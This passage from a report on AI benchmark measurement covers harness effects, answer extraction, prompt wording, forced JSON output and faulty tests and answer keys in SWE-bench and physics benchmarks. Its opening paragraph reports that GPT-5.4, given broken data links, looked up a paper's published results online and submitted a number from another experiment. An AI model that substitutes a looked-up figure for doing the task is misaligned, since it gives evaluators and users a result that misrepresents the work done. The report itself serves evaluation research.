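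In the CORE-Agent logs, GPT-5.4 got 56% of its answers by looking at a picture of a chart, compared with 1% in Codex, where it mostly read the numbers from the program's output. Across the models, agents that looked at a chart after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time. In one task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 met the same kind of fault in the same harness, but it deleted the links and made new ones. A flaw in a harness may therefore cause one model to fail a task without affecting another model's result.

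### Is the effect getting smaller?

The measured effect of the harness varies across other benchmarks. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Going from the simplest harness to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved them by 2.5 to 5 points.

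Liu and Han reached nearly the opposite conclusion with seven models and three harnesses. They compared how many task outcomes changed when they swapped the harness with how many changed when they reran the same one. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13% in both cases. Swapping the model changed 26% of outcomes.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Zhang and colleagues built their simplest harness without a way to retry a failed action or shorten a long conversation, and picked models whose scores were close. Liu and Han used three finished products, and models that ranged from weak to very strong. A harness without basic features lowers scores a lot, but the choice among good harnesses usually matters much less, at least for programming.

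METR found similar results when it measured time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with METR's very simple harness, and GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with METR's other standard harness. METR had worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, but quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result.

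On programming tasks, the gap between harnesses seems to be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. This comparison is only rough evidence, because the newer range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found spreads of 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both models score around 96%, which leaves little room for a harness to make a difference. The spread for Inkling, a weaker model, was 7.5 points.

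The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models Liu and Han tested were far from solving the hard tasks, and still no harness was better on average. They did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode lost 8 to 9 points with one model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

Outside programming, some gaps between harnesses are still very large. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. The newer GPT-6 Sol passed 39% and 32% in the same two harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found gaps of 5 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39 points for a tenth, a Qwen model.

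Some reported gaps are mostly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by almost 27 points, or four of the test's 15 tasks. Another model's score moved by two tasks when it was rerun with the same set-up.

Newer models seem to depend less on the harness in general, but evaluators can't assume that a given model and harness will work well together. A bad pairing looks the same as a weak model until someone tries another harness, so it can lead evaluators to underestimate the model.

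A model may use different amounts of text in two harnesses even when its scores hardly differ. Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. With the same token budget, it would run out much sooner in mini-SWE-agent.

### A common harness or one for each model

Using the same harness for every model is meant to make the comparison fair. If one company tests its model in a harness that its engineers have refined for months, and a rival's model runs in a basic one, the scores reflect the engineering as well as the models. The Center for AI Safety gives this reason in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* for running every model in the same plain command-line harness. Evaluators can also mislead themselves by tailoring a harness to each model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard*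 (2025) that this can turn into "hill-climbing", or adjusting the harness until the score on that particular test goes up.

A common harness isn't equally fair to all models, though. Its designers had some models in mind, and it may suit others as badly as CORE-Agent suited GPT-5.4. It also becomes outdated. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved "significantly", according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

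A harness that suits the model is therefore the better choice for finding out what the model can do. It is also closer to what customers buy, since many use a model with its maker's harness. The HAL team had planned on the assumption that models and harnesses were largely interchangeable. After the Opus 4.5 result, Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold and that the team was looking for harnesses that suit particular models.

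A model doesn't always perform best in its maker's own harness. On *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of drug-research tasks, the Pi harness beat Claude Code by 4.4 points on Claude models and Codex by 5.5 points on GPT models. Scores can also differ between versions of the same harness. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it gave up much sooner. A report that names Codex without its version therefore omits information needed to interpret the score.

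Adding more tasks to the benchmark does not settle the matter. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. With many tasks, their measure comes close to

ρ = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × harness))

ρ depends on two quantities, how much models differ on average across harnesses and how much a harness's effect varies from one model to the next. If every model gained five points from a better harness, the ranking would stay the same and ρ would be 1. If some gained and others lost, ρ would fall. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because every new task would run through the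 same few harnesses.

The most useful addition is a second harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two harnesses, keeping everything else the same and describing both harnesses in full. Liu and Han would also run each set-up a second time, to show how much scores vary when nothing has changed. If a model does much better in one harness than in the other, the lower score is a poor measure of its capability, but picking the best of many harnesses also introduces bias.

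## Answer formats and the extraction of answers

After a model responds, the extractor searches the text for the answer. The extractor is often only a few lines of code that look for a pattern, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If a correct answer doesn't fit the pattern, the grader never receives it.

### One response, three answers

A problem in GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, asks what Eliza earns in a 45-hour week if she gets $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. Suppose a model responds like this, with four hash signs to mark the final answer:

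```
Regular pay: 40 × 10 = 400
Overtime pay: 5 × 12 = 60
#### 460
This covers all 45 hours.
```

Three reasonable rules read three different answers from it.

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Take the number after the marker | 460 |
| Take the last number in the response | 45 |
| Take the first number after "answer is" or after an equals sign | 400 |

Only the marker rule extracts the correct answer here. If the model had left out the marker and ended with "Eliza earns $460", the marker rule would have found nothing and the last-number rule would have been right.

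To measure how much this choice matters, Verma saved Qwen3-8B's responses to all 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored them with three rules of this kind. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after the marker gave 87.87%, and searching loosely for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. Scores for the same responses therefore differed by up to 36 points. The loose search often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

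The highest of the three scores isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a wrong response can happen to end in the right number. Verma recommends using a checker that treats 18, $18 and 18.0 as the same answer, and testing it on responses that people have labelled.

### How often the extractor matters

The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues found that extraction rules can greatly lower some models' scores while hardly affecting others. The software for RedSage-Bench calculates several scores from the same responses but doesn't mark any of them as official. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference answer, while prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. Primus-Merged, a security model, scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match because it often gave the right letter and then kept writing. RedSage-Qwen3, from the same researchers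 as the benchmark, scored 10.8% under exact match and 86.0% under prefix match.

The median difference across the ten models was 1.3 points. The difference was less than 2 points for six models and 24 points or more for the other four.

In another task, models are told to put a severity vector on the last line of their response. The vector is a string of codes that rates how dangerous a software flaw is. One extraction rule checks only the last line, and another takes the last vector anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one found a vector. In one case, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then filled the rest of its 32-line response with unrelated text, so the last-line rule found nothing.

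Unreadable answers can also raise a score, depending on how the software counts them. On one CTI-Bench task, the extractor found an answer in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both answers were correct, and the benchmark ignored the other 998 responses, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting those 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Under the audit's standard pipeline, with a new prompt and new responses, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

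In that pipeline, GPT-5.4 both extracts and grades the answers. Its instructions forbid it to repair an answer or to credit one that appears only in passing. When Llama-3.3 named the right category of flaw, then contradicted itself and never settled on a final answer, GPT-5.4 correctly recorded no answer. Human checkers agreed with it on all 80 decisions in a random sample and on 113 of 120 chosen for their difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same verdict on 99.6% of the responses it regraded. The seven errors in the hard sample included both undeserved credit and missed answers, so a model used this way needs checking too. It was still far more dependable than the rules it replaced.

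### Prompt wording

The wording of a prompt can prevent a model from giving any answer, so that even a perfect extractor would find nothing to extract. The CyberMetric prompt ends with an instruction to always reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a security model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%.

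This wording affected four of the ten models. They scored below the unaffected models by a median of 81.3 points and a maximum of 90.9. These gaps are only estimates of the wording's effect, since they come from comparing different models, but all four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

Less obvious changes to the prompt can also affect scores. On a task that asks for the attack techniques described in a text, the team compared a plain question, a question with four worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. A single model's score differed by up to 40 points between prompts, with a median difference of 7. The extractor reads only the last line, so a model that named the right techniques in its reasoning but left them out of that line got no credit. Some of the difference may also come from better or worse answers.

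Verma found that even the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's score. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after seeing the same five examples in five different orders. Its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and was lowest with the examples in their original order. This result comes from one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so the typical effect could be much smaller.

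### Two ways to score multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can present a question, compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and take the highest as the model's answer. The alternative is to let the model write a response and extract a letter from it.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters works only if the software measures them at the position where the model would put the letter. A chat model may begin with "The correct answer is", and then the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the response mean little.

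Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Written answer, no examples | 77.2% |
| Written answer, five examples | 75.2% |
| Probabilities, plain text prompt, five examples | 75.8% |
| Probabilities at the first position, chat format | 21.1% |

The last score is below the 25% that guessing would give on four options. It comes from combining a chat format with a scoring method that requires the answer letter to come immediately. The gap between scores from written answers and from this kind of probability scoring was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the models differed so much, but a tester who had tried the set-up only on Mistral-7B would have seen almost no gap.

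The security audit compared the two methods on eight models whose probabilities were available. (The services hosting GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't provide them.) On RedSage-Bench the median difference was 2.8 points. The largest was 40.9 points, for Gemma-4, which scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer. Qwen3.6 did better by written answer, scoring 85.9% compared with 59.2% by probability.

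The lack of a chance to reason first may not explain why Qwen3.6 did worse when scored by probability, because the same model did 23 points better that way on 100 computer-security questions from MMLU. Adding a fixed amount can't convert one kind of score into the other, and Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. But a large gap between the two scores means that at least one of them is a poor guide to what the model knows.

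### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Many tests, and many products, require answers in a format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field:

```
{"reasoning": "400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460}
```

A tester can ask for JSON in the prompt or force the model to produce it. Forcing usually means constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every next token that would break the format:

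p′(token) ∝ p(token) × 1[the token keeps the format valid]

The last factor is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for all others. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "First" 90% of the time and with an opening brace 2% of the time. If the format permits only the brace, the brace's probability rises to 100%, and the model has to continue from a token it would rarely have produced.

A format requirement could lower scores by causing the extractor to miss correct answers or by making the model reason worse. Researchers have argued about the second possibility since 2024.

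#### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Stricter answer formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks such as arithmetic, but raised scores on some classification tasks, apparently by limiting the model to the permitted answers.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the model could not use the reasoning to reach its answer.

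Tam and colleagues concluded that unreadable output was not the main cause of the lower scores. Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower on the last-letter task with JSON, although only 0.15% of its outputs were unreadable. Claude 3 Haiku's results on GSM8K are an exception. It averaged 87% when asked only for JSON and 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues report elsewhere that 60% of its JSON outputs on GSM8K were unreadable, so most of that drop probably came from answers that could not be extracted.

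In November 2024, the structured-output company .txt published Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply disputing the finding that models perform worse with structured output. The company has an interest in the question, but later results from Tam and colleagues also suggest that the effect depends heavily on the tool. With a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a given set of fields, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text and 87.0% in the older JSON mode. On the last-letter task, the model did slightly better with the new feature than in free text.

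#### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Verma separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using 200 GSM8K problems and five runs of each model with reasoning mode off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format lowered the three models' scores by a further 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the loss comes from the decoder, the part of the software that picks each token, and that asking for JSON does little harm.

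Fan (2026) tested four commercial models in *Capacity, Not Format* and reached a different conclusion. The models had to answer in a long JSON template with fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, steps and checks. As a control, Fan gave them similarly detailed instructions but let them answer in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a long prompt.

On GSM8K, asking for JSON changed scores by at most 4 points. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, two of the models did far worse:

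| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a format does harm when the model is already near its limit. But most of Haiku's loss came from the token budget, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. When Fan raised the budget from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, Haiku's score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for the theory, because the budget cut off none of its responses and a larger one raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

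Scores depended heavily on the size of the template. When the template had one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in the same set of runs. GPT-4o scored 17% when the template had only an answer field and 59% when it also had a reasoning field.

One result counts against the idea that strong models are safe from the effects of answer format. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the long-template test, down from 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service that runs the model, which is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

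#### How far the results conflict

Verma and Fan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that asking for JSON makes little difference on GSM8K. Verma didn't try harder problems, and Fan didn't test constrained decoding, so neither study contradicts the other's main measurement. Fan's results do contradict the broader claim that asking for a format never lowers performance much.

The more direct conflict is with *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which also compared requested and enforced formats. It tested JSON and three other formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

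| | Verma | Fan | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three open models | Four commercial models in the main tests | Six open and four commercial models |
| Tasks | School arithmetic | Easy and hard mathematics, logic, knowledge | Hard mathematics, science, logic, writing |
| Main control | Same task with JSON requested or enforced | Detailed instructions with a prose answer | Same prompt with and without enforcement |
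| Loss from asking | 3.4 points at most, with gains for two models | Up to 4 points on easy problems, up to 36 on hard ones | 3.9 points on average for open models |
| Further loss from enforcing | 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points | Not tested | 1.6 points on average for open models |

Both studies that tested enforcement included Qwen3-8B. Asking the model for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on the school arithmetic used by Verma and lowered it by 9.1 points on the competition mathematics used by Lee and colleagues. The studies also used different prompts, but the results would fit with formats doing more harm on harder problems.

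Verma's case against the decoder depends largely on Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The losses for Verma's other two models are not far from the average that Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also found an extreme case. Asking GPT-5.4-nano for XML, another structured format, lowered its score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points, but enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4. The model filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of solving it. So enforcing a format usually lowers scores only a little, but it can lower them drastically for a particular model and format.

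Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's tests but none in those by Lee and colleagues, who used a simple template. Haiku also did well with Fan's simple template. Fan's long template and small token budget explain most of the difference.

#### Lost ability or a lower score

Lee and colleagues found that a strict extractor missed correct mathematical answers inside unfamiliar markup, which made answer formats look more harmful to reasoning than they were. When they used a language model as the grader instead, the measured loss in accuracy shrank but did not disappear. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy should have risen too if unreadable output had been the main problem, but it was slightly lower than without enforcement.

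Models seem to reason less when they have to follow a required format from the start. In tests by Lee and colleagues, 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-text ones. Letting a model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Fan recovered most of the loss for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini in a similar way. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose combining both steps in one response, with format constraints that begin only after the model produces a trigger token.

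A required answer format can hide a model's answer or disrupt its reasoning, but which of these happened matters little for judging capability. A model that can solve a problem in free text and then put the answer into JSON is able to do both. A test that requires both at once may give it a lower score, which underestimates its capability unless the test is meant to measure doing both at once.

### When the format is part of the task

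Following the required format is sometimes part of the task. If a model's output goes straight to another program, a correct answer in the wrong format may be useless, so a benchmark of such work should count format errors as failures. In a test of security knowledge, there is no such reason to fail a model for writing "The answer is B" instead of "B", unless the designers say they are also measuring whether it follows the format.

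Even when software has to read the output, a valid format doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Verma tested this with function calls, in which a model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. Enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of readable calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced readable calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy at about 55%. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether a model chose the wrong call or formatted the right one incorrectly.

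The software that reads the calls can still score them wrongly. Verma left out a fourth model, which wrote its calls in its own format that the benchmark's software could not read. The software marked only 10.5% of the model's calls correct. On questions where the right response was to make no call, the model scored 97.5% because the software counted calls it could not read as no call.

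## Tests and answer keys that reject correct work

Even when a correct answer reaches the grader, the grader can mark it wrong if there are errors in the answer key or, for software, in the tests that graders usually run. Correct work marked wrong is called a false negative, and wrong or incomplete work marked right is called a false positive.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose a model does a share t of the tasks correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of the correct work and accepts a share a of the wrong work. The expected score is then

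observed score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

The first term is the correct work that gets through, and the second is the wrong work that gets through. If the grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, a model that solves 90% of the tasks will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Other models fare differently with the same grader:

| True success rate | Observed score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
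| 20% | 26% | +6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 82% | −8 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

If a model's true score is t, and a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong work and rejects a fraction r of correct work, the measured score differs from the true score by (1 − t)a − tr. As t rises, there is more correct work to reject and less wrong work to accept, so false negatives matter more. The two kinds of error cancel out at t = a/(a + r), and a perfect model scores 1 − r. The same grader can therefore overstate the scores of weak models in a benchmark's first year and understate those of strong models in its third.

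As models improve, false negatives make up a growing share of recorded failures. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct work and never accepts wrong work. If a model solves half the tasks, about one in 20 of its recorded failures is correct work. That share rises to about half for a model that solves 95% of the tasks, and to about five in six for one that solves 99%. This is why people who examine the failures of a very strong model tend to find so many faulty tasks, as the Princeton team did when it regraded CORE-Bench by hand.

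The formula simplifies by treating r and a as fixed. Grading errors usually cluster in particular tasks, where the tests reject nearly every correct solution. They can also differ between models, since a model that writes code the way the original programmer did will have fewer correct solutions rejected.

### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer fixed the problem in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and added tests to confirm the fix. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It must change the code so that two sets of tests pass. The first set failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after, and checks that the change has not broken anything else.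 The model fails the task if any test in either set fails.

Grading a model's code by running the project's own tests takes little effort and reveals errors that a reader could easily miss. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, often after a long discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with a particular wording. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion that the model never sees.

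OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings for each task, so these figures probably overstate the problem. It discarded every task with a serious flag and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing unfair tasks contributed to the increase.

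### The ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

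- Narrow tests, in 35.5%, insist on details of the code that the description doesn't mention.
- Wide tests, in 18.8%, check for features that the description doesn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, which includes a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user asked for the diagrams to show each variable's type when the code states it. The developer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function by name, although the user's request doesn't mention the name. If a model wrote equally good code under another name, or built it into an existing function, the import would fail. Python would then stop before running any of the tests in the file, so the grader would record a failure without checking a diagram.

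A task's tests can cover problems that its description leaves out. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the description mentions only that a function misses one root of an equation. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, or about 82 tasks. If no correct solution can pass those, and the other 418 tasks are sound, a model can score at most 418 out of 500, or about 84%, by solving problems. The best score, 80.9%, was only 3 points below that. On this reading, the top model had solved about 97% of the sound tasks, and the slowdown came mostly from the tests.

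The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, but a model can sometimes pass one by guessing what a test checks for or by remembering the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If 31 of the top model's passes were on flawed tasks, its success rate on the sound tasks would be 89% instead of 97%.

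The second assumption is that the tasks OpenAI did not audit are sound. Because o3 solved them consistently, at least one kind of solution passes, but the tests could still reject other correct solutions. Such faults would lower the highest score possible for models that approach these tasks differently.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the engineers judged the tasks correctly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the benchmark, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. OpenAI's review is more persuasive for the tasks it covered because of how many engineers examined each one. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the count. The 84% is best treated as a rough guide to where the score stops revealing much about programming ability.

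### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks but takes them from project histories in much the same way. Five months later it withdrew the advice. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

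A strict test may be defensible if it checks a project convention that a competent programmer would learn by reading the surrounding code. The agents in the audit had access to each project's files, so they could distinguish these conventions from requirements that nobody could have inferred.

#### How a model could still score 80.3%

A model that passed no broken tasks could score at most about 73% by the agents' count, or 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents considered broken, or 105 of those that the engineers did.

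Part of the explanation is that some faults make a task easier. Tests with low coverage check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents chose it for 4.1% (about 30). But even if the best model passed all of these tasks, it would still need 26 to 36 more passes on tasks with other faults.

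Those passes are possible because a strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them. A model that follows a project's naming habits may choose the expected name. It may also have seen the original fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged in their launch announcements that there are signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro.

The ceiling calculation doesn't work for SWE-Bench Pro because its scores include both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. OpenAI's counts of broken tasks don't show how many attempts fell into each group.

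#### Measuring the error rates directly

In May 2026, the company Datacurve tried to measure how often coding benchmarks' tests misjudge code. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each code change solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct implementations 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

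VentureBeat's wording suggests that 24% of correct solutions were rejected and 8.5% of wrong ones were accepted, so r is 24% and a is 8.5% in the formula. A model with a true success rate of 80% would then score 62.5%, and a perfect model 76%. If the percentages are instead shares of all attempts, the average score across the ten configurations would be 15.5 points too low (24 − 8.5).

The first reading conflicts with the best reported score, 80.3%, because it implies that even a perfect model should score lower. The rates may differ between models, or the 30 tasks may have been unusually bad. If the rejections were concentrated in a few tasks, the 24% would have a standard error of up to about 8 points. The judge, a language model reading code, could also have made mistakes. But Datacurve's sample was random and included both successes and failures, so it provides some evidence about the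 benchmark as a whole. Both readings suggest that false negatives considerably lower strong models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys in science contain errors too, and the hardest questions are the most difficult to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team adapted each problem to have a numerical answer, which avoids disputes over whether two formulas are equivalent.

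OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Its initial score was lower because its answers to several more problems differed from the key. The researchers checked those problems with the specialists who had supplied them and found subtle errors in the human solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

The team also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and widened the answer key to accept the ones the models had used. The one problem that Astra failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

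#### Six physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a much larger audit led by Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers review questions from six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent model errors the team classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from a grader rejecting a correct answer, and only 19 from a mistake by the model.

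The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose sharply after the corrections. These are its results on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100 | 87 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

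The four rises have different causes. On PHYBench the main problem was the grader, a program that compares formulas by their structure. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer, but the grader gave no credit. Removing 13 faulty questions could have raised the score only to about 30%, so most of the increase must have come from other changes, mainly better grading.

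HLE-Physics, the physics part of a broad set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, is a less convincing case. The team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removed 86 of them as faulty. The model's original score is equivalent to about 95 correct answers, which is 82% of the 116 remaining questions, so removing the failures is enough to explain the whole rise. Questions with no valid answer should be removed, but the team did not look for faulty questions among those the model had passed, so the corrected score could be somewhat too high.

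On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, the experts repaired 29 questions and removed one. The grader stayed the same, so the rise in scores came from better questions and answers.

The CritPt result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The benchmark's official answers are private, so Ansari and colleagues worked out their own. Even before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed, compared with the 32.3% that the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported on all 70. The choice of challenges can't fully account for this gap, because the model would have scored 66% on all 70 even if it had failed the other 14. Something in the official answers or the grading must explain much of the gap, but the team could not determine what without seeing those answers.

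A small omission made answers to one CritPt question impossible to grade. The question asked for the lowest energy of a model of interacting spins, with the strength of each interaction set to 1. It didn't specify which of physicists' two common ways of writing spins to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

#### Scientific programming

SciCode, a set of research problems that models solve by writing programs, had similar faults. On its public leaderboard, the best models of 2026 scored around 60% or a little less, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked the science behind every test problem. It dropped one problem that had no unique answer and documented 262 defects in the remaining 64. Of these, 192 could make the grader reject a correct solution, while only 8 made a test too lenient. The rest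 had no clear effect on scores.

The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention. One problem asks for a program that splits a matrix into two factors. Two valid methods give results that differ in the sign of one column, but the answer key accepted only one. Other tests required the program to draw random numbers in the same order as the original program, or to match its result so closely that it had to reproduce the same rounding errors. Detecting 150 of the 192 harmful defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, so ordinary proofreading would have missed most of them.

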